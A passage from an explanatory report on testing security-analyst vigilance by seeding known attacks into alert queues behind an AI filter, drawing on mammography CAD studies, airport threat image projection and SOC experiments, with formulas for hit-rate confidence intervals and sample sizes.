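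If people review the audit sample in a separate pile, they know that almost everything in it is harmless. Mixing the 475 audited alerts into the escalated queue hides which are which, but it produces a queue of about 984 alerts with a prevalence of 1.0%, roughly half that of the escalated queue alone. Placement also matters for seeds, which test different reviewers depending on whether they enter before or after the filter.

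### Machine marks on mammograms

An auditor reading a closed alert normally knows that the AI classified it as harmless, and an analyst reading an escalated one knows that the AI flagged it as suspicious. Psychologists have studied how such labels affect people searching for rare cancers with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the reader to check. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, summarises earlier experiments in which people found more cancers when the software marked them correctly. When it marked the wrong place or left a cancer unmarked, they missed many more than people who had no marks. Another experiment found that wrong marks did more harm when targets were rare than when they were common.

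Part of the explanation may be that the software's marks sort images much as a filter sorts alerts. In Kunar's experiments, 100 of 1,000 mammograms contained a cancer. The software marked the cancer in 60, marked the wrong place in 20 and left 20 unmarked. It also marked a quarter of the 900 healthy images. Cancer was therefore present in 26% of the marked images but only 2.9% of the unmarked ones. People who noticed this had good reason to search unmarked images less carefully, so they might have missed more of the cancers there even if they didn't trust the software blindly.

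Kunar tested whether the timing of the marks mattered. The participants came from a university volunteer pool and had no training in reading mammograms. In one experiment, 20 of them could ask to see the marks after looking at the image, but they did so on only 34% of images. In another, participants missed fewer cancers overall when the marks always appeared after a first look than when they appeared together with the image, and they raised no more false alarms.

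Kunar also cites an eye-tracking study in which people at first looked at less of an image when they knew that the software's marks would follow, as though they were relying on the software to catch what they missed. The net benefit in Kunar's experiment still suggests that seeing the image first is better, at least when people must see the marks afterwards.

Later experiments replaced the marks with a written verdict beside the image, which is closer to what an AI filter gives an analyst. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested 152 students in four experiments, each with 300 mammograms and a cancer prevalence of 10%. The software flagged 20 of the 30 images with cancer and 90 of the 270 without. Flagged images carried the message "Cancer Present" or the less certain "Cancer Likely", depending on the experiment. Unflagged images carried no message in two experiments and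 an explicit all-clear, "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely", in the other two.

The students still relied too much on the software, even though it didn't mark a particular spot on the image. They missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only on flagged images, with no all-clear on the rest. The benefit of definite wording is more surprising than that of omitting the all-clear, because earlier work had found that people searched more thoroughly after being told that the software was fallible.

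These results give SOCs a reason to hide the AI's verdict from auditors until they have recorded their own. They may also apply to the escalated queue, where every alert in effect carries a "Cancer Present" message. In the example, 98% of those messages are wrong, compared with 82% of the students' messages. Analysts might learn to discount the AI's opinion, or they might escalate too many alerts, as people do when the software wrongly marks healthy tissue. None of the experiments described here tested which would happen.

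Clinical results are mixed. Patterson and Kunar cite a large study that found no improvement in breast screening when radiologists used the older marking software. They also cite newer research in which an AI system, acting as an independent second reader, matched or outperformed a second human reader. Independence may help because neither reader sees the other's verdict before deciding.

Attacks are far rarer in the auditor's task than targets were in any of these experiments. Even among the unmarked mammograms in Kunar's study, cancer was about 900 times as common as attacks are in the example's closed pile, and the readers found cancers often enough to remember what one looked like.

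## Threat image projection at airports

Airport baggage screeners also look for threats that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts stored images of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real baggage. Screeners learn whether they caught each one, and the software records the results.

### How a projected threat reaches the screen

The images come from a library. In 1999 the library on American bomb scanners held 1,600 images, and the makers planned to expand it to 2,400, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999).

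A fictional threat image shows a single object, such as a gun, which the software merges into the X-ray of a bag passing through the machine. A combined threat image shows a whole bag with a threat inside. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain that combined images work only where screeners can't compare the picture with the real bag. They suit checked baggage better than a checkpoint, where the bag may be next to the screener.

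Merging a single object is harder. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) describes what the software has to do:

1. It selects a threat from the library.
2. It gives the threat a position and an orientation in the bag.
3. It blends the two images, allowing for the material and density of the threat and of anything it overlaps, so that the colour and brightness look right.
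4. It applies the same processing, such as edge enhancement, to the threat and the bag.

*Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System* (Fobes and McAnulty, 1995) describes the screener's procedure in a trial that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned at Los Angeles International Airport. A screener who suspects a threat presses a TIP button. If the threat is a projection, the machine confirms this, marks the threat and then erases it so that the screener can check the real bag. If it isn't, the machine notifies the screener and the supervisor, and normal security procedures follow. A screener who lets a projected threat pass gets a message reporting the miss. In the systems that Hofer and Schwaninger describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), this message appears when the screener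 has not responded within a set time.

TIP systems differ in how much information they log. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes a trial on a scanner that uses software to flag possible explosives before a person looks at the bag. It lists the data to log as the screener's identity and login time, the bag, the type of alarm, whether the image was a projection, the screener's decision, and the times at which the image appeared and the screener decided. A supervisor can calculate hit rates, false alarm rates and decision times from such a log. The Los Angeles device recorded neither false alarms nor the number of bags, so its data could give a hit rate but not d′ or c.

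### How often threats appear

Few sources give an actual projection rate. The FAA's plans and the Inspector General's audit contain these:

| Setting | Source | Projected images | Share of bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles checkpoint, 1995 plan | Fobes and McAnulty | 2 to 24 per screener per shift | not stated |
| CTX 5000 pilot, 1996 plan | Cormier and Fobes | 1 per 75 bags, ranging from 1 per 50 to 1 per 100 | 1.3% |
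| American bomb scanners, typical in 1999 | Office of Inspector General | 1 per 100 bags, plus or minus 25 | 1% |
| One busy scanner, 1999 | Office of Inspector General | 1 per 8 bags, plus or minus 2 | 12.5% |

The typical American setting raised prevalence from almost nothing to about 1%, a level at which people in the laboratory still missed many targets.

On the bomb scanners, though, people judged only the bags that the software had flagged, much as analysts see only the alerts that an AI filter escalates. If a scanner flagged a fifth of bags (an invented figure) and projected one threat for every 100 bags scanned, a screener would judge about 21 images for every projected threat, a prevalence of nearly 5%. The same number of seeds makes up a larger share of the queue after a filter than before it.

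The size of the library limits the projection rate. At one image per 100 bags, one machine could screen 160,000 bags before a library of 1,600 images started to repeat, but at one per eight bags it could screen only 12,800. Cormier and Fobes planned to test whether repetition matters by showing screeners 16 images, half of which they had seen about three weeks earlier, and asking which ones they recognised.

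### The FAA's trials

Researchers had suggested adding artificial signals to the work of radar operators and factory inspectors, who also watch for rare events, long before airports adapted the idea for TIP. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) describes a military version, called embedded training, which introduces simulated threats into a working system where real ones are rare and gives operators quick feedback on their responses.

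The FAA took up the idea after a 1990 law required it to improve the human side of airport security. It invited manufacturers to offer systems, but only EG&G Astrophysics agreed to let the agency evaluate its TIP device. The trial in Los Angeles was scheduled for July to November 1995.

Fobes and McAnulty planned to recruit 24 certified screeners who would work with TIP at one terminal and 30 who would work without it at another. They expected about 20 to remain in each group. Everyone would take a computer test before the trial, a second test four weeks later and a third eight weeks after that. Each test had 200 bag images, 25 of which contained a simulated bomb. The researchers kept the groups in separate terminals so that the control group would not learn of the other's special treatment and become demoralized. As a result, any difference between the terminals, such as in their managers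 or passengers, could look like an effect of TIP.

The trial would count as a success only if the TIP group found more bombs without raising more false alarms. This standard fits a training programme, but it could reject a system that counteracted the low-prevalence effect, because screeners who only lowered their criterion would find more bombs but also raise more false alarms. According to the plan, TIP would work partly by making screeners expect threats and so lowering their criterion, but their sensitivity would also have to improve.

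The tests also had a bomb prevalence of 12.5%, far higher than in real baggage. They could show whether screeners had become better at recognising a bomb, but were poorly suited to showing whether screeners had become more willing to report one at work.

Fobes and McAnulty left the results to a later report, so their document shows what the FAA hoped TIP would do but not its actual effects. The main questions were still open in 1996, when Cormier and Fobes wrote that nobody knew what projection rate was needed to get the benefits.

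Their trial, planned for San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila, would follow 10 to 15 newly trained screeners, who would receive about five projected images a day at first and two a day later. About a fifth of the images would show harmless bags that had set off the scanner, so that a projected image would not always show a bomb. The researchers could also check whether screeners treated projected false alarms differently from natural ones, which would suggest that they could tell which images were projected.

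To meet the minimum standard for success, screeners had to do about as well on a test after two weeks of TIP as before it. The plan had no control group, so even a good result could not have shown that TIP caused it.

### Screeners who switched it off

By 1999 the FAA had TIP on its certified bomb scanners nationwide and intended to use the data to set performance standards for screening companies. The Inspector General's auditors found that the FAA had told airlines to "turn TIP on" and given them little other guidance. Some airlines and their contractors ran the system as they saw fit, and others ignored it.

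Auditors found unauthorised access to the TIP settings at five of 12 airports. At two of these, machine operators had learned passwords meant for supervisors. At one of the two, operators had turned TIP off several times or changed its settings. Once, they raised the rate from one image per 50 bags to one per three and removed the random variation, which would have let them predict when the next image would come. The auditors reported the problem, but when they returned, the password was unchanged and somebody had disabled TIP on one machine.

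The FAA replied that airline and screening company staff had no such access. Two days later, the auditors revisited an airport and met an airline employee who had changed the rate.

The auditors concluded that comparisons between airports would be misleading, and they advised the FAA not to rely on any TIP data until proper controls had been in place for some time. The FAA agreed. The auditors also warned that screeners could learn the pattern even without a password if images came too often or the rate seldom changed. The typical setting had a similar weakness. If the machine followed it exactly, at least 75 bags would pass between one projected image and the next.

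### Where rules require it

In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the FAA was about to add TIP to carry-on bag scanners. Officials said the aims were to make screeners more diligent and to record their responses.

Many countries now require TIP. Under European Union rules, many airports take screeners off X-ray work if their TIP hit rate falls below a minimum, and let them return only after remedial training and a test of reading X-ray images. In the United Kingdom, QinetiQ processes airports' TIP data and sends a monthly summary to the Civil Aviation Authority and the Department for Transport, according to its paper *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

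### Keeping screeners alert and measuring them

Showing that TIP keeps screeners alert requires evidence that it changes how they respond to real threats, but measuring their performance only requires recording how they respond to projected threats, provided that these resemble real ones.

Cormier and Fobes predicted that without TIP, screeners would gradually forget how to examine a suspicious image, because they never saw a real threat, and would become reluctant to flag bags. Analysts might become similarly reluctant if they heard mostly about their false alarms. TIP gives screeners threat images to find and shows them the ones they missed, which ordinary work does not.

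This is a reasonable prediction from laboratory work, but the FAA's plans contain no results to support it. Later researchers say TIP improves detection, yet neither the 2022 nor the 2025 study of realism compared screeners who had worked with TIP to screeners who had not.

Threat image projection has better support as a way to measure performance, at least for whole groups of screeners. At the European airport in both studies, screeners caught 88% of projected threats, and earlier research elsewhere had found rates of about 80% and 90%. But a hit rate alone does not distinguish a skilled screener from one who flags a lot of bags, and an individual's score is based on far fewer images than an airport's average. Cormier and Fobes noted that supervisors sometimes help resolve an alarm, so a recorded decision may not be one person's work. They planned to judge individuals by separate tests.

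### How real the projected threats look

If screeners can spot a projected threat by its flaws, their hit rate on projections is a poor guide to how well they detect real threats. For the 2022 study, researchers first interviewed nine screeners. Five said that TIP sometimes put threats in impossible positions, such as through the solid heel of a shoe, or at odd angles to everything else in the bag. Four mentioned threats placed where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. None had noticed clues outside the image, such as a noise or a short delay.

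Another 51 screeners then rated 600 projected images that had appeared on 14 X-ray machines at the airport, and at least 12 of them judged each image. They rated 24% as showing an artefact, meaning a visible fault in how the threat was placed or aligned, and 26% as depicting an unrealistic scene. In total, 34% had at least one of these problems. The screeners rarely reported faults in colour, size or sharpness.

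Among images of loose items in a tray, 65% had an artefact or an unrealistic scene, compared with 8% of images where the threat was in a bag.

The 24% probably overstates how many artefacts screeners notice at work. The raters had an hour's instruction on what to look for, took as long as they liked and could display a frame around the threat. When asked whether an image looked artificial, before they considered particular faults, they said yes for only 14%.

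Riz à Porta and colleagues then tested whether artefacts make threats easier to find. They gave 83 other screeners from a large European airport a simulated screening task with the same 600 images. Each image had one version with the projected threat and one without. Each screener judged 600 pictures, a quarter of which contained a threat. They used a path model, a set of linked regressions, to separate the effect of artefacts from the effects of the threat's orientation, the objects covering it and the clutter in the bag.

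Threats in impossible positions were no easier to find once the model allowed for the other factors, but badly aligned threats were detected about 6.5 percentage points more often. The researchers suggest that an odd angle attracts attention early in a search, whereas a screener can notice that a bomb passes through a shoe only after seeing the bomb. Since about one image in six had an alignment artefact, removing all of these artefacts would have raised the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The orientation of the threat and the objects covering it had about five times as much influence.

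The researchers take this as strong evidence that screeners search for threats rather than artefacts. It does show that artefacts can't explain most hits, but it is weaker evidence about behaviour at work, because threats were far more common in the simulation than at a checkpoint, and the researchers did not add or remove artefacts experimentally. The images also came from single-view machines, so newer scanners with three-dimensional images may have different faults.

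Easy bags distort the score more than artefacts do. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of bags with little in them, the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points. The same drop from the airport's 88% would raise the miss rate from 12% to about 22%. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so the ordinary TIP score overstates how well screeners would do against a real attacker.

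Projecting fewer threats into sparse bags and trays would help with both problems, since only 6% of the images with at least moderate clutter had artefacts. Airports that use whole-bag images can also inspect each one before adding it to the library.

Comparing screeners' performance on projected and real threats would test realism more directly. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image Projection* (2000), Monichetti and Snyder proposed such an experiment for the FAA. It would count hits, misses and false alarms separately for real threat items, single projected objects and whole-bag images.

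## Placing known attacks in an alert queue

A seed is a known attack, or a realistic imitation of one, placed among real alerts. It needs convincing related records because a security analyst can also check the account, the machine and everything else that happened that hour, whereas a bomb projected into an X-ray image only has to fit that one image.

The closest counterpart of TIP in security is *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020), which creates that trail by replaying recorded attacks into the network traffic a SOC watches. The idea comes from LIGO, an American observatory that detects gravitational waves. Its physicists cannot know whether the instrument has missed a real wave, just as a SOC cannot know whether it has missed a real attack. They therefore add artificial events at random moments and check that the system reports them.

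### The four parts of SAIBERSOC

1. The trace library holds recordings of network traffic, each from one stage of an attack, such as a scan for open ports or the theft of data. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.
2. The generator joins several recordings in the order a real attack would follow. It rewrites the network addresses so that the victim appears to be a machine the SOC protects, and saves those details as an answer key.
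3. The injector replays the attack to the SOC's sensors, which raise alerts as they would for real traffic. It can do this in the live network or in a separate copy filled with recorded background traffic.
4. The reporting part compares the analysts' report with the answer key by matching text such as the attacker's address.

Rosso and colleagues require the method to work in any SOC, cover every kind of attack the SOC is meant to catch, look real to analysts who don't know what is coming or when, and link each report to the attack that prompted it. The last two requirements are hard to combine because the software must identify every seeded attack without making it recognisable to analysts.

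### The test with 124 students

The researchers tried the method on 124 master's students, who worked in 63 groups as Tier 1 analysts on a copy of a real university SOC. About half of the groups had the default set of 19,731 detection rules. For the rest, they switched off 2,753 rules about activity an open university doesn't police, such as chat programs and the anonymity network Tor. Neither of the injected attacks triggered any of those rules, so every group had the same attack alerts, but the groups with fewer rules had fewer harmless alerts.

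One attack imitated the Mirai botnet. The attacker guessed a password and then scanned the internal network from the victim's machine, which set off several high-priority alerts. The other exploited a flaw in Exim, a mail server program, and set off exactly one. After 40 minutes of training, the students had 50 minutes to investigate and could file up to five reports.

| | Default rules (32 groups) | Irrelevant rules off (31 groups) |
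|---|---|---|
| Reported the Mirai attack | 10 | 12 |
| Reported the Exim attack | 9 | 17 |
| Reported both | 1 | 7 |
| Reported neither | 14 | 9 |
| Reports about anything else | 54 | 60 |

Across both attacks, the miss rate was 70% for groups with the default rules and 53% for the others. The difference was statistically significant for the Exim attack and for finding both attacks, but not for Mirai. Removing harmless alerts raises prevalence, so the result is consistent with both the low-prevalence effect and overload. Rosso and colleagues suggest that the extra alerts overwhelmed students or left them no time to find a second attack.

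The researchers had expected the attack with a single alert to be harder to find, but 26 groups reported it and only 22 reported the noisier one. Groups that found an attack described its stages about equally well under both configurations. The researchers had predicted this and took it as a sign that the method doesn't report differences where there are none. But these comparisons had only nine to 17 groups per configuration, so the researchers could have detected only a large difference.

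The students also knew that at least one attack was coming. They earned exam credit for finding one and lost nothing by filing false reports. The experiment is good evidence that injected attacks can expose a difference between two SOC configurations, but it doesn't reliably measure how often people miss an attack they don't expect.

### From the laboratory towards a live queue

Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, at the same university, later used the tool with professionals in *'Give Me Structure'* (2023). They took 178 alerts from a network that a commercial SOC in Eindhoven had recorded only for technical testing, so none of its analysts had investigated them. They then injected ten malware attacks, which set off another 22 alerts. Ten newly hired analysts each judged 80 alerts in a copy of the SOC's system, at a prevalence of 11%. The five who had learned a fixed sequence of checks recognised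 89% of the attack alerts, and the other five recognised 66%.

In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) again replayed ten attacks, this time to sensors in the SOC's pre-production environment, a working copy for testing changes before they go live. Five analysts thought aloud while they investigated. Nobody attacked a real machine, and the analysts knew they were taking part in a study.

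Engineers send artificial attacks through live systems, mainly to test detection rules. Hutelmyer (2022), in *Synthetics*, describes a design from the retailer Target in which a program regularly sends in a log entry that should trigger a certain rule, and the test fails if no alert arrives in time. A tag on the entry can silence the alert or send it elsewhere. Google's *Use event simulation for detection coverage evaluation* describes a similar feature that keeps alerts from labelled events out of analysts' triage dashboards and case files. These tests don't check how analysts respond to alerts, although in Target's 2013 breach people failed to act on the alarm.

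No SOC appears to have published an account of placing unlabelled attacks in its live queue, revealing them after each decision and keeping the scores, as airports do every day in baggage screening. A SOC that wanted to do this would have to combine these partial precedents with the lessons of TIP. Much of the design would be extrapolated from baggage screening, and nobody has published a test of the complete design.

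### The life of one seed

A SOC can choose which attacks to seed from the techniques in ATT&CK. It would make sense to favour techniques that analysts rarely see, and to include attacks that trigger a single alert as well as attacks that trigger dozens. Seeds that are too easy can inflate analysts' scores, as happened with airport screeners when threats were projected into nearly empty trays.

A seed made by replaying a recorded incident keeps the messy detail of a real attack, but the recording comes from another time and often another network. Tsegai and colleagues could keep the original timestamps and machine names because they replayed the whole environment into a separate system. In a live queue, the seed has to match that day's records. Kersten and colleagues therefore gave the victims unassigned addresses within the customer's range and used the network's real internal DNS servers,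 but left the addresses of the attackers' servers unchanged.

The age of the recording and the choice of machine address both affect how hard a seeded attack is to recognize. In the 2025 study, analysts consulted outside services such as VirusTotal for evidence of an attack in 80% of their investigations of attack alerts. If a recording is old enough for those services to have flagged the attacker's servers, the seed is probably easier to recognize than a new attack. Using an unassigned address avoids conflicts with a real machine's records, but an analyst who looks up the machine will find no history for it.

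One way to produce a known attack is to run it on a test machine, using a tool such as MITRE's CALDERA that carries out attackers' techniques. The logs then record what the machine actually did, but the machine still needs a believable user and some history of ordinary work. Running attacks in a laboratory is also slow and laborious, so Microsoft has tried having AI models write the logs instead.

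In May 2026, Microsoft published a method for generating attack logs with AI. A model takes an ATT&CK technique and a description of what the attacker did, such as using the Windows utility forfiles to run a disguised command, and writes log entries that name the program, the program that started it and the command line. Microsoft compared the results with recorded attacks and found that a series of prompts gave uneven results. A loop in which one AI agent wrote the logs, another criticised them and a third proposed corrections reproduced many more of the recorded events.

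Even so, the logs from the loop differed noticeably from real ones in file paths, command-line arguments and service names, which are details that analysts read. Microsoft's main measure was lenient about these differences, counting "forfiles.exe" as a match for the same program with its full path. It measured how many of the expected events the AI produced, so it barely reflected implausible extra ones. Microsoft also tried training a model with rewards for matching real logs, and concluded that this would take a substantial amount of labelled data. Its aim was to develop detection rules, where odd-looking entries are less likely to matter than in a queue read by people.

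*SLS-Bench* (2026) compared incident logs written with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to real logs from 14 systems. Single messages looked realistic, and their variety and order deviated slightly from those in the real logs. Ambiguity and conflicting evidence, which make triage hard, were much harder to measure. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) avoids contradictions between records by having a rule-based program write the logs and an AI model write only the prose. That division would suit seeds, since one impossible login could give a seed away even if its wording is natural.

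Generated attacks placed in a real alert queue may have quirks that the real alerts lack, which could help reviewers recognize them. A fully artificial dataset can avoid this problem. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) describes a generated dataset of 381 ordinary log messages and four from an insider threat, so both kinds could share the same quirks.

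The records that support a seeded alert have to be in place before the alert appears, and the scenario has to fit the date. A login with an employee's stolen password means something different when the employee is visibly working in another system than when the employee is on holiday. Seeded alerts should arrive at irregular intervals, because auditors of American bomb scanners warned that screeners could learn a regular pattern.

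**Triage.** Analysts treat the seeded alert like any other. Nobody on the shift should know it was seeded, but somebody outside the shift must, in case it causes trouble.

A screener who reports a projected bomb learns within moments that it isn't real. The alert system should likewise reveal a seed when the analyst presses the button to escalate it, because an escalated alert can lead a colleague to disconnect a server, lock an account or telephone a customer. That may be too late, because analysts sometimes ask an employee about a suspicious login before deciding, and an AI filter with permission to contain attacks may act before any person sees the alert. Software can keep labelled events from starting automated responses, as Google's feature does. For manual responses, a SOC would need a rule that staff check with whoever holds the list of seeds before taking any disruptive step.

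An analyst who closes a seeded attack as benign should be told soon afterwards and shown the record that would have exposed it. Waiting until the end of the shift would make other analysts less likely to hear about the seed, but by then the one who missed it may have forgotten why they closed it.

For each seeded attack, the log should record its type, when and where it was inserted, the alerts it set off, the filter's result, whether anyone opened the alert, the analyst's decision and how long that decision took. Whether anyone opened the alert matters because an unread seed measures staffing rather than judgement. The SOC also has to remove or mark the seed's records so that later searches, statistics and training data exclude them.

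### Where the seed enters

| Entry point | What it tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs or network traffic | Detection rules, AI filter and analyst together | The seed must agree with all other records |
| Alerts, before the AI filter | Filter and analyst | Analysts see only the seeds that the filter escalates |
| Escalated queue | Analyst alone | The seed must look like something the filter would escalate |
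| Closed pile | Auditors | The seed must be in the sample that auditors read |

Inserting seeds into the raw logs is the most realistic option, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Suppose the rules catch 80% of seeds, the filter escalates 97% of the resulting alerts and analysts recognise 84% of what reaches them. Of 100 seeds, 20 set off no alert, the filter closes about two and analysts close about 12, so the SOC misses about 35 in total. A manager who saw only that total might blame the analysts for all 35.

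One attack can also set off several alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), which reports tests with attacks injected into a simulated SOC, counts the attack alerts that an AI model closes separately from the attacks left with no alert. If the model closes three of a seeded attack's four alerts, an analyst can still catch the attack from the fourth. In the same simulation, signature rules, which look for known patterns, found 73% of the attacks while raising 4,640 false alarms a day, but only 1% when limited to 100 a day. A SOC that seeds its raw logs could therefore count an attack as detected because a rule fired, even if no analyst would have reached the alert.

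Placing seeds after the filter tests the analysts separately from the filter. This is the closest match to TIP on bomb scanners, where people judged only the bags that the software had flagged. If analysts normally see the filter's verdict and reasons, the seed should include them too. The safest way to get them is to run the seed through the filter in a separate copy of the system and insert it into the queue only if the filter escalates it. Otherwise, analysts might be scored on attacks that would never have reached them.

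Auditors need seeds that the filter has wrongly closed, since obvious attacks would be too easy a test. The seeds have to go straight into the audit sample. Auditors in the earlier example read 5% of the closed pile, so they would open only about one in 20 seeds scattered through it at random. Seeds would also give auditors something to find, since real missed attacks would rarely appear in the sample.

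### How seeding goes wrong

Seeds may have features that give them away. Faulty alignment made projected weapons only slightly easier to find, but a telltale feature in an alert could help analysts more because they can search for it. If an analyst notices that every seed comes from a machine with "lab" in its name, one search will find the rest. An old date inside a file or an outdated program version can also give a seed away. A SOC might notice that analysts handle seeds faster than comparable real alerts, or that they search for the same odd term each time. It could also mix seeds with past real attacks and ask analysts to tell them apart. If they do clearly better than chance, something is giving the seeds away. Even if analysts can still recognize seeds, adding harmless ones, as the FAA planned for its bomb scanners, would stop them from treating every artificial alert as an attack.

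If all the seeds are of one familiar type, analysts learn to find that type. All ten attacks in the Eindhoven studies were malware recordings from one public website, which is reasonable for an experiment but would be narrow for a permanent programme. In the 2025 study, analysts used prior knowledge as evidence of an attack in 20% of investigations of attack alerts and 7% of investigations of harmless ones, often because they recognised a malicious address. In a live programme, hit rates would rise only for the seeded types. Comparing hit rates on the first use of each seed with those on later uses would show how much of the improvement comes from remembering the seeds.

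Analysts also talk to each other, and a good SOC encourages this. The Eindhoven researchers tested analysts one at a time and told them not to discuss what they had found. Only one analyst mentioned recognising an attack from an earlier alert. On a live team, analysts share a chat channel and read each other's notes, so the second person to see a seed may already know the answer. If the hit rate rises in the days after a seed first appears, analysts may be sharing the answer. The simplest remedy is to use each seed once. Staff turnover also helps, and about a year after the first experiment, the researchers reused 18 of the alerts with a new group of interns.

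The most dangerous failure is an analyst closing a real attack as a probable test. Airport software avoids this because the screener has to report a threat before learning whether it is real. A SOC could likewise require analysts to report an attack before they learn whether it is a seed, and count "I thought it was a test" as a miss. Such remarks in closing notes would be an early sign of this problem, as would analysts asking the person with the list of seeds before they investigate. Google's feature would not hide seeds well, since users can choose to display synthetic data in their own preferences.

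Labels for simulated attacks can hide a real attack even if no analyst makes a mistake. Google's software tags alerts that include simulated data and, by default, hides them from analysts. It also counts the real events behind a tagged alert separately, which suggests one alert can combine real and simulated events. If a rule adds up failed logins and some of them are simulated, a real attacker's attempts might end up in an alert that no analyst sees. Engineers should check for tagged alerts that contain real events. Programs that send events directly to Google's system have to add the label themselves, and if they don't, the system treats a simulated attack as real.

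Seeds can contaminate the data the AI filter learns from. If the SOC stores them as confirmed attacks, the filter may learn to recognise quirks of the seeds and overestimate how common attacks are. If staff close them as "test, no action", the filter may learn that such alerts are harmless, and so may people. Analysts who follow the sequence of checks developed by Kersten and colleagues look up how often an alert has fired before, and treat a history of harmless closures as a reason to doubt that it signals an attack. Someone might even narrow the detection rule because of those closures. To test for contamination, a SOC could hold back some attacks that it never seeds, and compare how the filter treats them and the seeded types before and after each round of training.

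Seeds also take analysts' time. Senior staff in the 2023 study estimated ten minutes per alert, and in the 2025 study an attack alert took a median of eight steps to investigate, compared with four for a harmless one. In the worked example, adding five seeds a day to the escalated queue of 509 alerts would raise prevalence from 1.9% to 2.9% and take about 50 minutes. Raising it to 10% would take 46 seeds and more than seven and a half hours. If real alerts wait longer on days with more seeds, the programme is reducing some of the protection it is meant to improve. It should pause during a real incident.

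Training outside the queue avoids most of these problems. *T1GER* (Glas, Kersten and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial SOC that gives new analysts recorded attacks to investigate in an isolated system with the same interface as the real one. In a trial with 144 students, a redesigned version of the exercise, with feedback on each task, taught them as much as the original in less time. Such exercises can teach people what an attack looks like, but trainees know there is one to find, unlike analysts on an ordinary shift.

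## Measuring misses with seeded attacks

A SOC knows which alerts were seeds, so it can calculate its analysts' hit rate on the seeds they opened. This rate can be misleading if there are too few seeds or if they are easier to catch than real attacks.

### How many seeds make a measurement

If analysts catch 18 of 20 seeds, their observed hit rate is 90%, but a worse team could do as well by luck. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the observed rate might be. If a team repeated the measurement many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval suits small samples:

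(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the share of seeds caught, n is the number of seeds and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 seeds, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 70% to 97%. The more common formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 77% to 103%, although the catch rate can't exceed 100%. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the American standards agency, recommends Wilson's method partly for this reason and says it works for nearly any sample size.

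The next table adds the time a SOC would need if it placed five seeds a day in its queue and shared them equally among ten analysts.

| Seeds caught | 95% interval | Days for the team | Days for one analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% | 4 | 40 |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | 10 | 100 |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | 20 | 200 |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% | 80 | 800 |

Comparing two hit rates takes more seeds than estimating one. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives a standard formula for the number needed in each group:

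n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two true rates are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To tell a 90% hit rate from an 80% one, a SOC needs about 199 seeds in each group. The example team would collect one group in the 40 days before a change, such as a new filter, and the other in the 40 days after it. To tell 95% from 90%, it would need about 435 seeds in each group.

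Large changes can be detected much sooner. If a whole team's hit rate fell from 84% to 58%, as in the earlier example of a stricter criterion, about 47 seeds before the change and 47 after would usually be enough to detect it. That is ten days of seeding in each period.

A team that catches every seeded attack may still miss others. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n seeds is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once m exceeds roughly 3/n. A team that catches all of 30 seeds can therefore be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about 10%, and it would need to catch all of 300 seeds to lower that limit to about 1%. Drug safety specialists apply the same "rule of three" to side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

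These calculations assume that each seed is an independent test. If a SOC uses ten versions of each of ten attacks, an analyst who doesn't recognise one version will probably miss the others too. With a correlation of 0.3 between results on versions of the same attack, 100 such seeds carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval for a hit rate of 90% widens to about 73% to 97%. A SOC therefore learns more by adding a new kind of attack than by adding another version of one it already uses.

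### Scoring one analyst

The example team can measure its hit rate in weeks, but a single analyst would need 200 days to see 100 seeded attacks. Distinguishing two analysts whose true hit rates are 90% and 80% would take more than a year.

If a manager ranks analysts on 20 seeds each, the ranking will mostly reflect luck. Suppose all ten analysts on a team have a true hit rate of 90%. Each has a 13% chance of missing four or more of the 20 seeds, so there is a 76% chance that at least one of the ten will score 80% or lower and look weak. Twenty seeds can still identify an analyst who is doing very badly. If an analyst catches eight of 20, the 95% interval for their hit rate runs from 22% to 61%, well below the rest of the team.

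Airports have faced this problem for longer and have far more data. Researchers there measure reliability, the share of variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. They can estimate it by splitting each person's results in half and checking how closely the two scores agree.

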